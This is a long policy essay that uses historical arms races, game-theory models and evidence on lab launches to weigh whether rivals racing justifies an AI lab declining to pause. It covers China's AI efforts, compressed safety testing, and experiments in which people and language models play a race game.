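In the late 1950s, American officials mistook what the Soviet Union could do for what it was doing. After it launched Sputnik in 1957, US intelligence predicted that it might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, after searching satellite photographs for launch sites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was probably about four. The early estimates relied heavily on what Soviet factories could produce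 if the leadership ordered it. Test scores have the same weakness as evidence about AI, since they measure what a rival can build but not what it plans to build next.

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of what restraint would have changed. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientific advisers under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the United States against an all-out effort to build one. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to proceed. President Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in November 1955. Under the rule for pauses, an American decision never to build the weapon would have delayed its arrival by 3 years.

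Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that if Truman had followed the committee's advice, the United States would have been safe even in the worst plausible case. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some hydrogen fuel in August 1953, and American detectors would have picked it up. The United States could then have started its own programme and finished not long after the Soviet one. Meanwhile, it would have had a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs, including a design more than 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. So the United States could have waited for evidence that the Soviet Union was going ahead without losing much.

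York wrote knowing how the Soviet programme turned out, which nobody in Washington knew in 1949. Soviet scientists had begun work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, and Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both men could be right, since restraint might have failed to stop the Soviet Union and still have been a small enough risk to be worth trying. To copy York's plan, AI labs would need a clear signal that a rival had gone ahead and enough reserve capacity to catch up.

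Biological weapons are a strong example for people who distrust restraint. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments got a clear picture of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989.

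In this case the rival did go ahead, in breach of a treaty, and hid it for well over a decade. Even so, the United States was not clearly wrong to stop. Its officials saw little military use for germ weapons in a country that already had nuclear ones, and restarting the programme would hardly have made anyone safer from Soviet anthrax. The Soviet scientists had their own version of the argument. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had really stopped, and so thought they were keeping up with a programme that in fact no longer existed.

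We can't estimate odds from four famous cases, since historians pay most attention to the dramatic mistakes. But the cases do suggest where to look, because governments learned more from captured papers, satellite photographs, radioactive fallout and defectors than from speeches or forecasts. With AI, the equivalent evidence would come from chips, data centres, the models themselves and people who have worked inside the labs.

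### Whether China is racing to the most advanced AI

American companies and officials made this claim well before they had much evidence for it. In May 2023 Sam Altman warned the US Senate that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress." The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. As Mateusz recounts, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

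The case that someone else would do it is strongest for Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is AGI. In 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on computing over three years, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate aim. Chinese companies' products make these ambitions believable. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in 2026, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, and Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* described Moonshot as competing directly with Anthropic and OpenAI on far fewer resources. It also concluded that copying American models had played at most a small part.

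Chinese labs have also kept up. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had short lags at launch, and a developer has to move about as fast as the leaders to keep its lag short. But the LessWrong analysis found that the gap between open and closed models had been growing since January 2025 on both public and private tests. Keeping pace is also easier for a follower, who already knows that the next step is possible. These results show that the labs are trying hard, but we can't infer from them whether the labs would move as fast with nobody to follow.

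The government seems to have a different goal. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, the Communist Party had not said whether it wanted AI that would let one country dominate the rest. It treated AI as one important priority among several and seemed most interested in particular uses. Later that year the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, whose main targets are for new AI-powered devices and software agents to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan reads much more like industrial policy than like preparation for a race to superintelligence, though a government could pursue these targets and a frontier project at once.

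The distribution of computing power is also evidence against an all-out national race. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. US chip controls explain some of that difference, so the figures are a better guide to what Chinese labs can do than to what the Chinese government wants. Chinese developers also give away the weights of many of their best models, which fits companies seeking users around the world better than a contest for lasting military dominance.

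None of this rules out a secret state project. Biopreparat stayed hidden behind ordinary laboratories while a treaty was in force. A frontier AI project would be harder to hide because it needs huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and China's known companies badly want the country's limited supply of advanced chips. If Beijing took over those companies' computing capacity, or if their best researchers and models suddenly disappeared from view, the case for a government race would be much stronger.

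Present evidence makes it very likely that several Chinese companies are trying to build the most advanced AI, and much less likely that the Chinese government is running an all-out race for a decisive advantage. The companies' efforts are enough for the delay calculation, because D arrives after 8 months whether its managers want to dominate the world or only to sell software.

Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" is a prediction about what China would do if the United States paused, and nobody has tested it. The behaviour of Chinese companies during an American sprint is weak evidence of how China would respond to a pause, because the sprint gives those companies a reason to hurry. Mateusz warns that an American crash programme could provoke the race it was meant to win, much as the American atomic bomb spurred on the Soviet one.

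Bessent's further claim, that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that no country gained a lasting advantage by being first with electricity, cars or computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. With most technologies, including most kinds of AI, the country in second place has a slightly worse version and soon catches up. The exception would be an AI that could improve itself so quickly that a lead of months became unbeatable. But in that case, the essay argues, the developers would have no time to correct the system's aims between versions. The strongest case for thinking the race matters therefore also gives the strongest reason to worry about what the winner will have built.

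## Predicting how rivals respond when one firm holds back

The delay estimates above assume that B, C and D keep their present pace when A stops. Whether B would speed up or slow down depends on what it would gain from racing if A stops and if A continues. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to compare those gains.

### When restraint is worth matching

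An arms race can look the same from outside whether or not the players would be better off stopping. Grace shows the difference with a game in which two players each decide whether to build a technology, such as a weapon or a powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. Grace then adds a chance of disaster if one or both players build, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table shows one player's average result.

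| What the two players do | No chance of disaster | 50% chance of disaster | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If there is no chance of disaster, each player does better by building, whatever the rival does. A player who builds gets 9 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if the rival builds. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both players build and end up with −1, although both could have had 0 by holding back. Neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking it.

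At a 50% chance of disaster, building alone brings −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 from joint restraint. If the rival builds, though, building is still better than holding back (−6 against −10). Each player now wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this a *stag hunt*. Both holding back and both building are equilibria, meaning that neither player would gain by changing only its own choice.

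With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 45% and a stag hunt between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, nobody should build even if the rival does. Grace admits the numbers are made up, and that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of the research. The real thresholds could therefore be much lower.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula for the lower threshold. If *W* is the value of winning safely and *D* is the harm from disaster, a player should answer restraint with restraint when the chance of disaster is above *W* / (*W* + *D*). The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they may well be in a stag hunt.

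The essay also quotes people who disagree. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any agreement would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy and a lag of months could become permanent. The writer Hunter Ash argues that building a superintelligence, unlike building a nuclear weapon, is the same act as using it, so a country that had held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence can't work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

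The essay replies that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. That is correct, because the formula compares holding back with building alone when the rival holds back, and the player doesn't lose to the rival in either case. But nobody knows for certain what a rival is doing. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of disaster, a player should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival will too. If the penalty for losing were 20 units instead of 10, the player would have to be more than 90% sure. So Ash's fear is a good reason to demand strong proof of a rival's restraint, but it doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

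In a comment on the essay, one reader suggests that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning as highly as they fear disaster, which would raise the threshold to 50%. A lab's chief executive could hold that view even if most of the public didn't.

A's managers therefore need to know how dangerous B's managers think the technology is. They can also influence B's view. If A has found a safety problem that B's models share, showing B the evidence could persuade B to stop if A does, instead of racing whatever A does.

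### What to do if the rival races anyway

Advocates of racing usually reply that restraint makes sense only if the other side also holds back, and that it won't. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) respond from the standpoint of a country that cares only about its own interests. They start with payoffs that advocates of racing would accept, then change them in three steps.

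| What the two countries do | Advocates' view | After adding the risks of racing | After reducing the prize | After adding gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The payoff when both firms race is lower because speed makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use to a developer that would fall too far behind if it stopped. Some remedies, such as new laws or an agreement between China and the United States, take time no matter how capable the models become.

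They lower the prize for racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A rival that is only slightly behind may still be able to defend itself, steal the leading model, or sabotage the data centres that run it. The last change raises the payoff when neither races, since countries that cooperate can share safety research and are less likely to go to war.

The final column is a stag hunt, but the column before it still favors racing, which ties with holding back if the rival holds back and is better by 1 if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on the gains from cooperation added in the final column, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how likely that cooperation is. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but the order changes only because of those gains, which an advocate of racing would dispute.

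They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race as well. They argue that no such race had begun by 2025, citing low government investment in frontier models, researchers who still moved between countries, and the many open-weight models. Like the evidence about China above, these signs are more relevant to governments than to companies, which were already competing hard.

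Grace goes further and describes a case where restraint is best even against a rival that spends nothing on safety. In this example, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Putting all your effort into safety reduces your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but half of your safety work also protects the rival's AI. Working only on safety is still the best choice, because getting the rival halfway to a safe system is worth more than a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe one.

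That result depends on B being able and willing to use A's repair. The repair might fit only A's models, or B might choose not to install it. If B would use it, A could do more good by finishing and publishing the repair than by staying 2 months ahead.

### How teams trade safety for speed

Labs decide how much care to take as well as whether to race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the decision about care. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

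A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If there are *n* teams and one of them cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

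- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- Its AI is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. It wins one time in *n*, so it loses *ε*/*n*.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or stays at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and *μ* equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of one half. Half of these races end in disaster. Each team gets 0.25 on average, but would get 0.5 if both chose full safety.

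If everyone's capability is public, only the gap *Δ* between the best team and the runner-up matters. The leader's safety level can be at most *Δ*/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If it were any higher, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to win. With maximum enmity and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so it causes a disaster four times in five. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the weakest teams take the biggest risks.

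The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, since a team that can live with a rival's success has less reason to gamble. More teams increase it in these rows, although Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. The risk also falls as *μ* rises, because a team gains little from recklessness when skill decides the race.

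In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about their positions in the race. A team that knows it is slightly ahead or behind also knows that cutting safety a little could determine who wins.

A's managers could cite this model in their defence, because a lab with a rival 2 months behind is under this kind of pressure. The model explains the pressure, but it doesn't show that anyone benefits from giving in to it, since all the teams would do better if they were all careful. It also simplifies a lot by assuming that the first AI settles everything and that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can see a rival being careful and decide to be careful in return.

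### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models that kind of response with two firms that care only about profit and can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed) at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

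No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, one could happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. In this model, pacing means developing at speed *g*, in step with safety.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate *α*, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate *β*. Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed compared with pacing. Three ranges follow, depending on the risk of disaster that racing creates:

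- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is stable. Even if both firms race, their profits grow faster than the risk eats into them, so either would abandon a joint slowdown.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable. A firm will pace if it expects its rival to, and race if it expects its rival to race.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, only pacing is stable. The danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

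Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 50% and cuts its rival's by 20%. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm does, and that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. Then only racing is stable if the chance of disaster is below about 9% a year, and only pacing is stable if it is above about 18%. In between, the firms could settle into either.

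The risks must be that high before these firms slow down because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. Faster safety research and more patient firms also widen the range in which pacing is stable.

In the middle range, slowing down alone may cost very little. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, then starts racing again, while the rival races throughout. The slowdown lowers the value of the firm's future profits, measured against its initial profits, from 0.3448 to 0.3396, a loss of 1.5%. A firm that cares only about profit would still refuse to slow down, but a board that cared even slightly about the public might accept that loss. A firm that refuses because slowing down would cost it money therefore has a poor excuse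 unless it says how much.

The pacing strategy also requires A to let B draw level, which A's managers may not like. When one firm is ahead, the other races until it catches up, and they advance together only after that. If the safety threshold is too far behind the leader, the leader loses too much by waiting for it and prefers to race forever. A lab that wants this arrangement to work should therefore start before it has gone far beyond what it can make safe.

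Pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, after a delay of length *L*. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for that long before its rival notices, which gives it a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*). In the middle range, pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough.

If firms discount future profits by 25% a year, the invented figures above imply that pacing would continue even if rivals took about 6 months to detect cheating, given a 9.5% annual risk of disaster. If the risk were 11.3% a year, detection could take about 21 months. The delay can be longer when the danger is greater because cheating is then worth less to firms. Outside evaluators who report on models before deployment would shorten the delay.

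The model is encouraging because it relies on neither altruism nor a government. But it assumes that both firms agree on where the safety threshold is, and real labs don't. If B's managers think their AI systems are still below the threshold, they will see no reason to slow down with A.

### Why information can help or hurt

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps firms restrain themselves. The results differ because the firms can use the information differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns how capable its rivals are and then makes one final choice, so it can only use the information to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can keep watching its rivals and change course. It can hold back today because it will see a rival break away and can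 then start racing again. The rival knows this, so it has less to gain from breaking away.

A test score that puts B 2 months behind shows A how little time it has for caution, which adds to the pressure to race. A series of scores during a pause would also show whether B had sped up. If labs publish their scores but don't intend to slow down together, the added pressure will probably be the stronger effect.

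### How people and language models play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested these ideas on people recruited online. Each person played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

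Unsafe choices increased the risk that the winner would lose everything. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player reached it only by choosing Unsafe every time. A player who finished behind did not face this risk.

Neither of the two preregistered predictions was confirmed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a gambling task, didn't predict their choices.

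A reanalysis of the data showed that players responded to each other. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, the odds of that player switching to Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe. This fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which the rival's choice shouldn't matter.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (*p* = 0.113) when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

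The experiment also doesn't measure how much danger competition adds, because every player had a rival. A disaster hurt only the player who caused it. Real labs might be more careful than the players because a disaster would hurt everyone, or less careful because others would suffer most of the harm.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time, while the Google models ranged from 73% to 83%. Most models stuck to a narrow range of strategies, whereas people used the full range.

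These rates don't reliably predict what the companies behind the models would do. The models' Unsafe rates rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when the researchers described the imaginary executive as very fond of risk instead of very cautious. A model may also fail to follow the game. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time.

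### Whether real firms react to their rivals

Companies competing for patents and new products are a better guide than volunteers playing for points. In theory, a firm that falls behind might work harder, or it might give up because it no longer expects to win.

In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson looked for such reactions in detailed records from ten drug companies. They found that a company's research spending was only weakly related to its rivals' spending, once they allowed for scientific opportunities that attracted all the companies. Much of what looked like a race was several firms responding to the same discovery. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner found more rivalry among makers of computer disk drives between 1971 and 1988. Firms that trailed the leader were the most likely to bring out a better drive.

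AI probably resembles disk drives more than drugs, because labs release new models every few months and customers can compare them within a day. A drug company's slowdown may go unnoticed for years. But the drug study is still relevant, because B might keep going for reasons unrelated to A, such as new chips or a promising research result. If so, A's pause would neither slow B down nor provoke it.

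The clearest AI example of one launch setting off another is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Google had already built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public, partly out of concern for its reputation. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google had been holding back alone, and it announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that a Google manager had overruled a risk evaluation's conclusion that Bard wasn't ready.

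In later cases, it is less clear whether a rival's release led a firm to release its own model sooner. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, but it had already planned to do so around then. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. An OpenAI executive said that the code red had helped the project but wasn't the reason for the date, since the model had been in development for months.

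By 2026 rivals were launching models almost simultaneously. On February 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's. Companies seem able to bring a launch forward by days or weeks when a rival moves, but building a model takes much longer. A sudden change of date most threatens the work that comes last, which often includes safety testing.

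Some evidence suggests that labs have shortened safety testing. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before its release in March 2023. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Washington Post later reported that the safety team had compressed its tests into about a week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

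OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said in 2025 that automated tests had made its checks more efficient. That could be true, so the number of days spent testing doesn't show whether the tests got worse. A regulator would learn more from a list of the tests the company planned and the ones it finished by launch day. In a similar dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety policy required. OpenAI denied that the policy required them in this case.

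Much less evidence exists about what rivals do when a lab holds back. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, but it must have trained that model before it could have reacted. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. That suggests they at least want to appear willing to slow down if the others do, as in a stag hunt, though supporting a joint slowdown requires no sacrifice until somebody has to slow down.

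OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 is the closest real case to A's. Two months later, its best model was level with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's general index, so OpenAI was still in the leading group. Nobody outside the labs can tell whether it would otherwise have been ahead, or whether its rivals used the time to check their own models. The case gives A's managers evidence that a firm can stay among the leaders after a short, partial pause, but little evidence about what would happen if A stopped completely for 6 months with B only 2 months behind.

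## Judging whether fewer rivals weaken the argument

Having few rivals weakens the "someone else will do it anyway" argument if those rivals are far behind or can agree to stop together. If the rivals are close and can't agree, two labs may race nearly as hard as five. The number of labs matters mainly because it affects how far ahead the leader is, how much of the harm from a disaster each firm bears, and how hard it is to reach an agreement.

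### What changes when there are few rivals

Fewer rivals usually means a longer lead. If each lab's capability is drawn uniformly at random from a fixed range, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the average gap between the best two labs is a third of the range with two labs and a sixth with five. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the further ahead a front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. But losing a rival lengthens the front-runner's lead only if that rival was in second place. If lab A leads lab B by 2 months, losing labs C and D, which are further behind, doesn't change that lead.

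When there are fewer firms, each also bears more of the damage from a disaster. Suppose a disaster would wipe out $1 trillion of AI companies' value. One of two equal firms would lose $500 billion, and one of five would lose $200 billion, so the first has more reason to be careful. But even a monopolist counts only its own losses, and most of the harm from a serious disaster would fall on the public. *The Suicide Region* (2025), a financial model of the race to AGI, concludes that the race stops only if the firms themselves bear the cost of ruin. A liability law could put more of that cost on them without reducing the number of firms. But nobody could collect from a company the disaster had destroyed, so the law would have to make firms pay or insure in advance.

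Agreement is easier with fewer parties. If C didn't exist, A would achieve no more by stopping alone, but a pact with B would cover all 6 months of the repair instead of 4.

Even two firms can fail to stop if they learn about each other too slowly, as in the pacing model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same problem when a firm that stops can never restart. But if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a certain point. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, so visibility matters more in this model than the number of firms.

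### Monopolists and threatened leaders

A firm with no rivals may have less reason to innovate. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow showed that a secure monopolist gains less from an invention than a firm in a competitive market would, because some of the new profit replaces profit the monopolist already had. Suppose a lab earns $60 billion a year from its present model and could earn $100 billion a year from a better one. Building the better model would add $40 billion a year to the lab's profit, while a newcomer with no existing profit to replace would gain $100 billion.

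Arrow's result is about cheaper ways of making an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the result can reverse for a new product sold alongside the old one. In that model, if the new product is better, a monopolist has a stronger incentive to innovate than a firm that would face a rival selling the old product. An AI lab's next model is usually meant to be better than its last, so we shouldn't assume that a monopolist would be slow.

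The monopolist must also be secure from newcomers. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens when a newcomer might get the invention first. Continuing the example, suppose the newcomer would then earn $40 billion a year and the existing lab's profit would fall to $30 billion. Winning is worth $40 billion a year to the newcomer but $70 billion to the existing lab, which would earn $100 billion instead of $30 billion. The existing lab will therefore outspend the newcomer. The same is true whenever one firm alone would earn more than two competing firms combined, as is usual because competition lowers prices.

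Other economists soon found exceptions to Gilbert and Newbery's result. Salant (1982) showed that the incumbent has no reason to pre-empt a more efficient newcomer if the winner can sell its patent afterwards. Jennifer Reinganum showed that when research might fail, the incumbent may again invest less than its challenger, for Arrow's reason. But A is a leader with a rival 2 months behind, so it is much closer to Gilbert and Newbery's threatened incumbent than to Arrow's secure monopolist.

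A small lead can end a race if research is predictable enough. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors, contrasts two kinds of earlier model. In one, progress is certain, and even a tiny lead lets the front-runner behave like a monopolist because the follower knows it can't win. In the other, past work gives no advantage, so nobody can pull ahead and every firm competes hard until the end. The leading AI labs seem closer to the second case, because none of them stays ahead on every test for long.

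### When a lab will accept one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the number of labs matters. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. A lab that does less capability research finishes later, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

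Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe arrives. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of about 11%. The condition for accepting one more month of delay uses five quantities:

- *V* is how much the total hazard would fall if every lab took one month longer.
- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
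- *k* is how much a head start helps a lab win the market. At Gan's value of 0.075, a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's by 2.5.
- *p* is the prize for winning the market, as a share of everything the labs would be worth at the end. The rest is value that each lab keeps whoever wins.

If one of *N* equal labs finishes a month sooner while the others keep their pace, it adds *V*/*N* to the total hazard, because it produces one *N*th of the danger. The lab gains *r* by getting its payoff a month earlier.

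It also becomes more likely to win. A lab with a 1/*N* chance raises that chance by *k*(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*) for each month of head start. Multiplying this by the prize, and dividing by what the lab can expect to be worth, gives a proportional gain of *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*. The lab is indifferent when the cost equals the two gains:

*V*/*N* = *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition:

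*V* = *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

The right-hand side is the *hurdle*. A lab accepts another month of delay only if *V* is at least that high. For a rule that binds every lab, the hurdle is just *r*, because the calculation includes all the danger and delaying everyone equally doesn't change who wins.

Gan assumes the prize is three times what each lab keeps regardless, so *p* is 60% with two labs, 50% with three and 43% with four. With three labs, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month.

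| Number of labs | Hurdle, per month | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

Going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 47, so most of the reduction comes from removing the last rival.

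The hurdle is higher for racing labs because speed helps a lab win the prize and each lab counts only its own share of the danger. With three labs, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12% if speed no longer helped a lab win, or to 33% if speed still helped but each lab counted all the danger that its research adds. Because the two forces multiply each other, a regulator could reduce the risk a lot by weakening either one, without closing any labs.

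### What the numbers depend on

These figures describe a hypothetical scenario rather than a forecast. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also chose *k* to produce the 50% research share for three labs. The model's results are the changes in behaviour from that baseline when the number of labs or the rules change.

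The figures for a monopoly or a common rule are particularly hard to take literally. Gan leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way, and few companies would cut research to 0.06% of their computing for almost six years. If a common rule could delay the end of takeoff by 12 months at most, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%, only slightly lower than with two labs racing.

Competition also matters less if the danger is smaller. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle for three labs is 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the chance by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed chance is below about 12%, no value of *k* makes three labs settle at a 50% research share, because they would go faster than that even if speed didn't help them win. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though not for a full-speed takeoff.

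Gan also assumes that safety knowledge grows with time. If it didn't, delay would only mean spending longer with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. Work like A's 6-month repair makes a month of delay valuable, and a pause without such work would be much harder to defend.

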